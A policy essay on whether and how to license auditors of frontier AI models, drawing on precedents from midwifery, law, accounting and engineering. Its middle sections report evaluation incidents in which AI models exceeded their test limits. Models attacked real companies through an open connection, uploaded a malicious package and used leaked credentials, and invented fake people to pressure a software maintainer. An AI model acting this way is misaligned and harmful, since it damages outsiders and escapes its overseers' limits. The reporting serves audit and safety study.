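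Finally, results may not carry over to real use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the ways Zero Energy differed from a real company's network. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching for intruders, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. These differences made the attack easier. But the network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old machines, so there were fewer ways in. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. An auditor could sign that GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network under these conditions, but would need much more evidence to sign a statement about a hospital or a bank.

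### When the evaluators make the mistake

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

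A trained signatory who checked before the tests began should have caught the open connection, because trying to reach an outside website from the test machine takes only a few minutes. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* now warns testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends that they rehearse an emergency shutdown. It came out in November 2026, after the damage, but most of its advice would have been familiar to any experienced security engineer.

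An auditor who arrived months later and read a sample of the records would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic found the first three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Those incidents spanned six test runs, so an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's search missed a batch of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

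Anthropic also got the explanation wrong at first. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), posted on 30 July, presented the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, and it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. A well-trained auditor should have refused to sign the July explanation, even though they might well not have found the right one by then either.

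Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that the problem was this severe. The company has since built a simulated version of the task, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. An auditor could therefore report the 30% rate but could not tell from it how often these models would do the same to a real company.

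AISI had a similar incident in July, for a different reason. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst run, a model invented several fake people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI gave the models internet access on purpose so that they could download tools, which was common practice among evaluators. It had judged the risk acceptable, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. A signatory trained in the common practice would probably have approved the set-up. The faulty prompts would have been easier to catch, because a colleague could have tried to solve the task from the instructions alone. AISI is now adding checks of this kind.

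The setup error in Zero Energy, which AISI disclosed in December, would have been harder to find. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Zorz notes that a security company had helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security architecture. An auditor who read the design documents would have been no better placed than these reviewers to find the error, because finding it required testing the router as it was actually set up.

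Once AISI learned of the error, it rightly disclosed it and explained that the models had in effect started with a foothold in the network, as Thesis9 reports. Next time it will test starting from a foothold and starting from outside separately. The result still supports the claim that the models can take over this network from a foothold, but not that they can break in from outside. An examination could reasonably test whether a candidate would narrow the claim in this way, which would be a better question than asking them to recall router settings.

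### What outside reviewers have been willing to conclude

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing yet to an independent opinion on the risk from a frontier model. In the first, a pilot in October 2025, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. The later reviews usually agree with Anthropic's conclusion but object to part of its argument.

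In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused largely by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR's review in May was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR found the evidence for this inadequate, partly because the staff survey provided little information about the overall risk, and partly because AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the company's report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since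 the model's release, including METR's own tests.

An auditor who had to sign before release would have had none of this later evidence. That is a problem for any scheme that makes release depend on the signature. Illinois avoids this by calling for a yearly audit, but then the auditor gives an opinion when people are already using the model.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The company and the reviewer could agree about the risk and still differ about whether the threshold had been crossed. If a framework attaches duties to such a threshold, a statement about compliance depends on the same uncertain judgment as a statement about risk.

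METR had unusually good access for this work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. But readers of the results can't retrace all of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The answer was therefore not obvious even to evaluators with this access.

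These reviews show that experts can write useful opinions on risk, but not that the opinions are accurate. METR and Anthropic have so far agreed that the risk of catastrophe is low, and no catastrophe has happened, but there probably would have been none even if the risk were several times higher than they think.

### Stating how much checking an opinion rests on

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, while METR's November assessment also drew on extensive non-public data. A member of the public could easily take the two for the same kind of assurance, since both are outside reviews of Anthropic by METR.

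*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show such differences. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
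|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company | The best of existing practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

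Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks like a move towards AAL-2, but nobody can yet do an audit that would rule out serious deception by a developer. So an honest lead auditor in 2028 may have to write that the conclusions hold only if the company has not hidden anything important. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model.

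Assurance levels would be a valuable addition to a signed report, but they measure only how thoroughly the auditor investigated. An AAL-2 audit could truthfully conclude that the evidence is mixed. A report should therefore state both the assurance level and, separately, the auditor's confidence in each conclusion.

### Lawyers sign uncertain opinions too

Lawyers have handled this second kind of uncertainty for a long time. American tax lawyers, for example, grade their written opinions. An opinion that a tax treatment "will" succeed means the lawyer is almost certain, "should" is weaker, and "more likely than not" means only a better than even chance. The opinion also lists the facts the lawyer has assumed, such as that the client's documents are genuine. A lawyer who gives a "should" opinion and then loses in court has not necessarily been incompetent. AI auditors could adopt much of this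 practice directly, and it shows that a professional can sign an opinion without being certain.

A tax lawyer predicts what a court would decide, and can learn from thousands of published decisions which kinds of argument tend to win. But an auditor who judges that a model has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe will almost never learn whether the figure was right. A confidence scale is much less informative when nobody can check whether the people using it are well calibrated.

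Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature. She thinks outside groups could be valuable, but points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods, she notes, for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The usual reply is that professions have often acquired licences or registers before their science was mature. Britain's Medical Act of 1858 set up a register of qualified doctors nine years before Joseph Lister published his work on antiseptic surgery.

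The reply is correct but incomplete. The register helped patients tell trained doctors from untrained ones, and examiners could already test useful knowledge such as anatomy. AI evaluation also involves skills that can be taught, including isolating a test machine, checking that a task can be solved, working out what twelve failures prove, and claiming no more than the results support. An examination in these skills would give some assurance about a statement that the tests were run properly. But a surgeon who passed every examination in 1860 could still infect a patient, because examiners could not test knowledge that nobody yet had. Someone who signs a statement that a frontier model's risk is acceptable is in roughly the same position, and an official licence might lead the public to trust that statement too much. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly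 designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

Civil engineering is a more useful precedent for opinions on risk. California began licensing civil engineers in 1929, the year after the St Francis Dam collapsed and killed more than 400 people. William Mulholland, the engineer responsible for the dam, had inspected a leak about twelve hours before the collapse and judged the dam safe. The coroner's jury recommended that no one person, however eminent, should again have sole judgment over a great dam. The same precaution makes sense for frontier AI. METR and Anthropic can study the same models and disagree about whether those models have crossed a warning threshold, so a second independent opinion would probably help more than a harder examination for the first auditor.

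## Whether to license, and whether to license people or firms

A second opinion is useful only if it comes from someone competent, so legislators still have to decide who may sign. They could let the developer choose the auditor, as Illinois does, or allow only licence holders to sign. If they require a licence, they also have to decide whether a person or a firm should hold it.

### The economic case for a licence

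Economists usually defend licensing on the grounds that customers can't judge the work, or that bad work harms people other than the customer.

If homeowners can't tell a well-trained electrician from a poorly trained one, they will pay both about the same. An electrician who spends a year on training then gets little in return, so too few train. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) build their economic model around this problem in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*. Licensing addresses it by requiring every electrician to train.

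This argument doesn't apply to the buyer of a frontier AI audit. The buyer is a company whose staff build and test models, so it can probably judge an auditor's technical skill better than any licensing board could. But customers, legislators and the public are in the homeowner's position when they rely on the published report. They did not choose the auditor, and they see only a redacted copy.

The buyer's expertise may even make things worse. A homeowner might hire a bad electrician by mistake, but a developer might hire a weak auditor on purpose, because a weak auditor finds fewer problems. A competency test would remove the weakest auditors from the market, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the competent ones. That problem has more to do with who pays the auditor.

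The argument from harm to others is much stronger here. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of construction work, where passers-by may bear some of the risk and the client may therefore pay for too little safety. With frontier AI, nearly everyone at risk is a third party. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have had no dealings with its developer. Few licensed occupations have as strong a case for regulation on this ground.

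Harm to outsiders is a reason for the government to act, but it could do the audits itself rather than license others to do them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking a company's claims was expensive or involved sensitive information. In aviation, for example, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses the auditors.

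Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations of AI models, and that private auditors do most governance and security audits under public oversight. Such a public body might need hundreds of employees. Their study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work, so it is weak evidence that civil servants would do better than private auditors. But the division of labour is sensible. Licensing private auditors is easier to defend for compliance audits than for opinions on a model's risk.

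### What a licence costs

A licence keeps some people out of the work, and those who remain can charge more. Kleiner and Soltas estimated the size of these effects using differences among American states in which jobs need a licence. For example, opticians who dispense glasses need one in only 21 states (Clement 2020, *The (negative) value of a job license*).

Kleiner and Soltas used survey data on the share of workers who hold a licence in each occupation and state. They compared, for example, opticians in a state that licenses them with opticians in a state that doesn't, after allowing for how the two states differ across other occupations. The method assumes these policy differences are more or less arbitrary. Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%.

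They also estimated that the gain in quality was not worth it. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, but this offset only 80% of the rise in price. Higher wages offset only 60% of what workers lost by training. Licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore most of the loss.

Applying the 12% figure to AI auditors would be a mistake, because Kleiner and Soltas measure the benefit of a licence by what customers will pay for it and assume that nobody else is affected. We can learn almost nothing about what an audit is worth to the public from what a developer will pay for a better auditor. Kleiner and Soltas also warn that their main results are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extrapolate to such occupations, they find that licensing appears to do more good than harm,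 but the extrapolation goes well beyond the range of their data.

The fall in employment is more worrying, because hardly anyone is qualified to audit a frontier developer. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor whatever the fee, and they can afford a high one. The greater danger is that a few licence holders would sign off on every audit and spend too little time on each.

The number of people a licence deters depends on what it requires. Kleiner and Soltas model a licence simply as a delay before a person can start work. An experienced evaluator could prepare for an examination in a few months of evenings, but could need an extra year to meet a rule like the 150 credit hours of university study that American states have traditionally required of accountants.

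Existing practitioners tend to support licensing, perhaps because new requirements often exempt them and then reduce their competition. According to *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* (Markovic, 2022), prominent American lawyers first promoted written bar examinations because they feared overcrowding and disliked the prospect of more immigrants and minorities in the profession. Some states later abolished admission by diploma specifically to keep out Black law students.

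AI auditing is a small field, so current auditors or their colleagues will probably write its first examination. When Groves and colleagues asked their interviewees who should certify AI auditors, many suggested their own organisation. They may be right, since nobody else knows enough to set the questions. But a regulator should at least stop them from setting the pass mark or deciding which other examinations to recognise.

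### Midwives

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied the years 1900 to 1940, when 22 American states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to license midwives. They compared the change in maternal deaths after each state's law with the change in states that kept their rules the same at the time. They allowed for fixed differences between states, national trends, and factors such as the number of doctors and the quality of milk and water.

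Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. The average in the data was about 650 deaths per 100,000 live births, so this is roughly 50 fewer. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War, so if the whole improvement came from those births, the death rate among their patients fell by about 18%.

Anderson and colleagues found no sign that deaths from tetanus or from infections unrelated to childbirth fell when states passed these laws. Those deaths should have fallen if the laws had passed just as everyone was learning about hygiene.

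The requirements varied widely. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California required them to hold a diploma from a recognised school and pass an examination. *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality* (2016), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports a larger effect in states that required an examination or a recognised school. The effect was also larger in cities, where officials seem to have enforced the rules more strictly. Both findings support examining AI auditors, and give reason to doubt that California's register of auditors, which does not test them, will achieve much by itself.

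Like AI auditing, midwifery was unregulated before the licensing laws, so a licence could weed out people who lacked the most basic skills. But a midwife usually had sole charge of the birth. Anderson and colleagues chose this period partly because a modern patient's health depends on many specialists, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of licensing one of them. A frontier audit is more like modern hospital care. The auditor arrives after other people have built the model, designed its safeguards and run most of the tests, and can only report on what they did.

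Examiners also knew what to teach midwives. Washing their hands and calling a doctor early prevented deaths, and beginners could learn to do both. AI evaluation has some equivalents, such as checking that a test machine is cut off from the internet, and licensing would probably help most with these. Where the basics are already widespread, stricter licensing may add little. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of US Air Force recruits by Kleiner and Kudrle, who found that recruits from the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work appeared to cost more in those states.

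Doctors led the campaign against midwives and blamed them for fatal infections, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies from the time found that mothers died more often when a doctor attended the birth than when a trained midwife did. So the midwifery laws both protected mothers and served a rival profession, and legislators could not have distinguished these two effects by listening to the doctors.

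### Lawyers

Lawyers should be the most relevant case, but the evidence on them is more limited. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, Rozema (2021) studied four states that began requiring graduates of a local law school to pass a bar exam in the 1980s, after previously admitting them without one. Rozema compared how often the authorities publicly sanctioned graduates from before and after the change, using lawyers in nearby states to account for other trends.

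For about ten years, there was no clear difference in public sanctions between lawyers admitted without the bar examination and those who had passed it. By then, 1.7% of the first group had been sanctioned, against between 0.8% and 2.0% of the second, according to the conclusion of *Rozema* (2021), reprinted on TaxProf Blog. After 25 years, the share was 5.1% without the examination requirement and 3.9% with it, a difference of 12 lawyers per thousand. The examination may not have caused even this modest difference, because the states changed other rules at about the same time. Some, for instance, added a separate ethics examination or barred people with felony convictions.

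Markovic found that lawyers in Wisconsin who were admitted by diploma received public discipline at the same rate as those who had passed a bar examination. But Markovic also cites studies from Tennessee and Connecticut in which lawyers who had failed the examination were more likely to face discipline later, and one from California that linked lower scores with more discipline. These studies compare different people, though, and those who struggled with the examination may also have ended up in riskier kinds of practice.

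This evidence reveals little about competence. In Connecticut, only 4% of violations concerned a lawyer's competence. A bar examination could make lawyers much better at law while hardly changing the number who mislead clients. All the lawyers in these comparisons also had law degrees, so the studies measure what an examination adds to three years of approved legal education. AI auditors have no common degree, so an examination could make more of a difference for them.

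Regulators would find such a study even harder to run on AI auditors. A client who loses a case may complain about the lawyer, but a developer with a favourable audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders will seldom learn that the auditor missed something. There would also be very few auditors. A government that licenses them should therefore not expect to learn from disciplinary records whether the licence works. It could learn more by having a second team repeat a sample of audits.

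A licence to sign seems worth having, mainly because the possible harm to outsiders is so large. Evidence from midwives suggests that licensing can help when examiners test skills that matter, though evidence from lawyers suggests that the gain may be small. This favours a cheap licence that covers only the signature and that a capable evaluator can get quickly. It does not support requiring a licence for everyone who runs an evaluation, which would shrink the field just when it needs to grow.

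### What a regulator could approve

Lawyers qualify individually. The Solicitors Regulation Authority also authorises law firms in England and Wales, but working for an authorised firm doesn't make someone a solicitor. A regulator of AI auditors could approve the person, the firm, the process they follow, or some combination.

A personal licence puts the holder's career at stake. The holder can refuse to sign and take the licence to another employer, which gives them some protection against a boss who wants to please a client. A regulator can also suspend one person without closing a firm that much of the industry depends on.

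No one person has all the skills a frontier audit requires. Auditing how a company manages its AI systems is a much easier job, yet the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, describes the skills it requires as "not naturally present in one person". A frontier audit also requires knowledge of biological weapons and computer break-ins. An examination covering all these subjects would either be too hard for almost anyone to pass or too shallow for a pass to mean much.

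Accrediting the firm suits teamwork better. Assessors can check whether the firm has a biologist and a security engineer, whether its computers are secure enough to hold a developer's secrets, and whether someone reviews its reports before they go out. The bills in Congress take this approach. But accreditation describes the firm only at the time of the assessment. Its best people may leave the following month or spend their time on another client.

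In process certification, an assessor approves a method, such as a fixed procedure for testing whether a model can break into a network. This would have helped in Anthropic's tests in which Claude models attacked real companies, because a procedure that began by trying to reach an outside website would have revealed the open connection. But there are few settled procedures to certify. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Most of the documents were proposals or conceptual work, so practice may be somewhat better than this suggests.

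A process certificate can also mean very little, because it doesn't show how much a company did to meet each requirement. One AI auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could comply with some requirements of ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, by doing "the littlest amount" or an enormous amount.

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) makes a more radical argument for certifying processes. It points out that licensing has no terms for what a credential certifies when its holder did not produce the work. AI agents already do some of the reading in this field, including Anthropic's search of its test transcripts for incidents. The paper suggests certifying particular AI-assisted workflows, or making the person who signs strictly liable for whatever the AI produced.

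The first suggestion is reasonable for large searches, where an assessor could plant known incidents in the transcripts and count how many the agent finds. But Anthropic's search missed a batch of transcripts, and a certified agent would have missed it too if nobody had supplied the batch. Somebody still has to ask whether the agent was given all the transcripts, and it is useful to know who was responsible for asking.

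### Britain starts with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three of these options: professional certification or registration for individuals, certification of processes, and accreditation of firms. It concludes that work on certifying or registering individuals has the greatest potential in the near term.

It rejects the other two for now, mostly because the standards are missing. UKAS, the national accreditation body, was piloting accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO 42001, but there was little else to accredit firms against. Certifying processes could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and a fixed certificate would make it harder for a firm to improve its methods. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products,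 approval took six months to a year on average, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. Many firms opted out of the scheme because of the cost.

These objections apply to individuals as well, though less severely. An examiner also needs to know what good practice is, and according to the roadmap, nobody is sure which combination of skills the work requires. Research for the government with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks, regulation and ethics. Technical auditors need a deeper understanding of complex systems, while those who audit a company's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. For these reasons, the government thought setting up a regulated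 professional body immediately "may be premature".

The roadmap's aims also differ from those of Illinois. It is largely a plan for economic growth, covering more than 524 companies whose work ranges from checking recruitment software for bias to advising on regulation. People could still do this work without the certification it describes. The roadmap is therefore better evidence about the order of steps, with an agreed list of skills coming before any examination, than about whether a frontier auditor needs a licence.

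The AI Assurance Consortium, which is supposed to draw up that list, launched in June 2026 after a nine-month wait. BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, chairs it. In its first year the consortium has to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information auditors need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry advisory group and expects auditing to be the first specialism to get a professional certification.

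If the consortium keeps to its timetable, the skills framework will be ready by about June 2027, roughly six months before Illinois starts to require audits. Any certification would come later. The framework could still save other governments a lot of work, but they should read it with care. BCS has called for the registration of AI assurance professionals and already offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI, so it may benefit from the scheme it is helping to design. Because the framework covers the whole market, it may also include very little on testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

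### A licensed signatory in an accredited firm

Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some form of certification or accreditation, but they did not expect it to solve everything. Clients may not be able to tell a serious credential from one that only looks good. Experienced evaluators may not bother to get certified, and the certificate could then become a sign that its holder is new to the field. It could also go out of date quickly.

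A compulsory licence would remove the first two problems, since clients would no longer have to judge the credential and experts would need it to sign. But it can't force experts to become signatories. Someone with a good job testing models might decide that signing isn't worth an examination and the risk of being sued, and the licences would then go to people who are more willing to do the paperwork. A short examination that experts respect would help, and so would the separate tracks that Groves and colleagues recommend, which would let people show what they are good at.

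Brundage and colleagues propose a similar but more detailed accreditation programme. A foundation tier would test knowledge of AI systems, auditing methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. A firm could earn accreditation by employing people with these credentials and having good quality controls. People without credentials could still do limited work such as technical analysis, so that beginners can enter the field. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to train academics, many of whom already have the technical skills.

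They want the "AI evaluation ecosystem" to set this up, so evaluators would accredit one another, at least at first. They also propose a separate oversight body that could revoke accreditation. Without that body, incumbents would control the programme, as they did the bar examination.

Financial auditing already combines a qualified person with an approved firm. In Britain, a company's auditor is usually a registered firm, but a qualified individual, the "senior statutory auditor", signs the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. The firm provides the staff and quality controls, and the signature shows which individual was responsible for the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that requiring such signatures has improved financial audits.

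This combination seems to be the best fit for frontier AI. Illinois and the federal bills each provide only part of it. Illinois will have a named signatory whom nobody has examined, and the federal bills would license an organisation without examining whoever signs for it. The main drawback of requiring both is the burden on small specialist groups, which may have excellent evaluators but no compliance department. They could work as subcontractors to an accredited firm or form a consortium, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. But the lead auditor could then become a "front", signing for a subcontractor who did all the real work.

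### One signature on cyber and biology

Suppose a developer claims that a new model can't take over a well-defended company network without human help, and that it gives no meaningful help to people trying to make a biological weapon. The lead auditor spent ten years as a security engineer and knows only the biology she learned at school. Her team includes a biologist from another organisation.

She can check most of the cyber claim herself. She can log in to the test network, look for errors in its set-up, and confirm that a skilled human could complete the task. By reading the failed attempts, she can see whether the model was stuck or ran out of time. If it was still making progress, she can have the test rerun with a larger budget. Her conclusion would probably be narrower than the developer's, covering only this network and this amount of effort, but she would have reached it using her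 own judgment.

The biology claim rests on an experiment. Forty volunteers tried a laboratory task with the model's help, and another forty tried it with only the internet. The task used a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Nine people succeeded with the model and six without it, and the developer concluded that the difference was too small to matter.

She can see that this is wrong without knowing any biology. With so few volunteers, the model's true effect on the success rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 25, so the model might more than double a person's chances. She can also check whether the developer assigned volunteers to the two groups at random, whether the graders knew who had used the model, and whether the volunteers had the same version the public will get, but with its safeguards turned off. A good general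 examination could cover all of this.

But she can't tell whether growing the harmless virus is a fair substitute for the difficult part of making a weapon, so she has to trust the biologist. If the real obstacle is a different step, the experiment could be run perfectly and still be irrelevant. She also has to trust the biologist on whether the graders marked the work correctly, and whether a strange piece of advice from the model was a mistake or a clever shortcut. She may not even be allowed to read the answer key, because such material can be too sensitive to share widely, as Brundage and colleagues note.

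She can make that trust more reasonable by having a second biologist grade a sample of the results without seeing the first one's grades, and by having each write down beforehand what result would change their mind. She learns something important if they disagree, but even if they agree, they may share an assumption that everyone in their field makes, which she has no way to detect.

International auditing standards require an auditor who uses an outside expert to assess the expert's competence, objectivity and work, but leave the auditor solely responsible for the opinion. That works fairly well when an accountant relies on a property valuer, because the accountant can look up what similar buildings sold for. In an AI safety evaluation, it would make the lead auditor responsible for a judgment she can't assess. American engineers have an arrangement that would suit this situation better.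 On a large building, the structural engineer and the electrical engineer each put their professional seal on their own drawings.

An AI audit could do the same. The biologist, with an endorsement in biosecurity, would sign the finding on biology. The lead auditor would sign the whole report and state where she had relied on that finding. The Illinois Act requires only the lead auditor's signature and the names of the others, but nothing in it seems to prevent the others from signing too.

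When several specialists sign an evaluation, each may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part, so the lead auditor should still be responsible for how the parts fit together. Suppose the biologist concludes that a model is safe because its safeguards block dangerous questions, while the security team finds that an intruder could steal the model. A thief could remove the safeguards, and the biologist's conclusion would no longer hold. Each specialist could do good work and still miss this problem. The lead auditor should catch it, and an examination for lead auditors should include a similar case.

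## The degree requirement and the knowledge examination

A regulator could require candidates to hold a degree before they sit an examination for lead auditors, but it would have trouble choosing the subject. In the example of the cyber and biology audit, the lead auditor may have studied computer science, her colleague certainly studied biology, and a third member of the team might have come from an accounting firm. Requiring a degree in one of these fields would exclude good people from the other two. The regulator could instead accept a degree in any subject, as the SRA does, but a history degree, for example, is no evidence that its holder can tell a good experiment from a bad one.

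Finishing a degree in any subject takes several years of sustained work, and graduates probably write better reports on average than other people. American accountants have tested, more or less by accident, whether requiring extra university study of this general kind improves a profession.

### The accountants' fifth year

To become a certified public accountant (CPA), Americans once needed 120 credit hours of university study, or about four years. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in 1983, and every other state eventually followed. Supporters of the "150-hour rule" expected better training and better recruits. But most states did not increase the amount of accounting or business that candidates had to study, so the fifth year could cover almost anything. Oklahoma's legislators tried to require graduate courses, but the bill failed after four-year universities lobbied against it.

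Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, estimated the rule's effects by comparing states that adopted it at different times. The number of first-time CPA examination candidates fell by 15%. The rule deterred weak candidates, who would have failed all four sections at one sitting, but also strong ones, who would have passed all four, perhaps because they had better alternatives to spending another year qualifying.

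Barrios then followed the careers of more than 23,000 CPAs in 11 states through their online CVs. Those who had qualified under the rule were not promoted or made partner any faster than the others, and they left public accounting at about the same rate. Promotion is an indirect measure of how well someone audits, and people choose what to put on a CV. But accountants with master's degrees did rise faster, so the data could reveal at least some differences.

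The rule also made the profession less diverse. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2024) found that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates than among others.

By June 2026, about 42 states had passed laws or changed rules to let candidates avoid the fifth year of study, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025), a running tally. The new route usually requires a bachelor's degree, two years of experience instead of one, and the same examination. The profession's model law has included a third route since 2025, as Liger-Burton (2025) explains in *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*. Utah's legislators went further and voted to remove both the 150-hour and the 120-hour requirements from statute, Fortune (2025) reports. The states acted mainly because they were short of accountants,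 so their decisions are not much evidence that the fifth year was useless, and Barrios's results are better evidence.

Barrios studied a requirement for a fifth year of education on top of a four-year degree, and the first four years may well be worth more than the fifth. But AI auditing can't spare 15% of its candidates for a benefit that no one has found.

### Becoming a lawyer without a law degree

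England and Wales already license solicitors without requiring them to have studied a particular subject. A school leaver can qualify through a salaried apprenticeship of about six years at a law firm, which includes sitting the SQE. Everyone sits the same examination, so the SRA doesn't have to decide which preparation is best.

A few American states have an older version of this. California, Virginia, Vermont and Washington let people study under a lawyer or judge instead of attending law school, and then take the bar examination.

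The English approach would suit AI auditors better than requiring a specific degree. Some of the best evaluators are self-taught, and a regulator has no good way to rank a physics doctorate against five years of penetration testing. But dropping the degree makes the examination more important, because no equivalent of a law school will have tested the candidates beforehand.

### From the job to the syllabus

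Examiners should start by finding out what the job requires. Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck did this for lawyers. They interviewed lecturers, students and alumni of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, and identified 26 skills that make a lawyer effective, from legal research to listening. They wrote examples of good and bad performance for each skill, then asked thousands of alumni whether the examples were realistic.

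That method needs many people who already do the job, and Illinois won't have any lead auditors until 2028. Examiners could start from mistakes instead. During the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army Air Forces collected accounts of specific occasions when airmen had done something well or badly, and worked out which abilities had mattered. AI evaluation already has a fair number of mistakes to draw on. Evaluators have left a test machine connected to the internet, written prompts that misled the model about what the task allowed, and counted a missing survey answer as a "no". For each case, examiners could ask what an auditor would have needed to know to catch the mistake.

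The people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the work requires technical, legal and risk-management expertise. Many thought statistics and data science were the foundation of the technical part. One wanted people who could turn legal requirements into technical specifications. An auditor said risk-management expertise helps people tell the difference between auditing a client and helping it prepare for an audit.

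A first syllabus might look like this:

| Area | Topic | How long the knowledge should last |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Sampling, uncertainty and the design of experiments | Decades |
| Technical | Whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure | Decades |
| Technical | Isolating and securing a test environment | The principles last; the tools change |
| Technical | How developers train models and connect them to tools | A year or two |
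| Technical | Current methods for drawing out a model's abilities | Perhaps months |
| Law and policy | Turning a legal duty into something an auditor can check | Decades |
| Law and policy | The Illinois Act and other current laws | Until legislators amend them |
| Risk management | What counts as sufficient audit evidence, and how to record it | Decades |
| Risk management | Independence and conflicts of interest | Decades |
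| Risk management | Developers' safety frameworks and their thresholds | Until the developers revise them |

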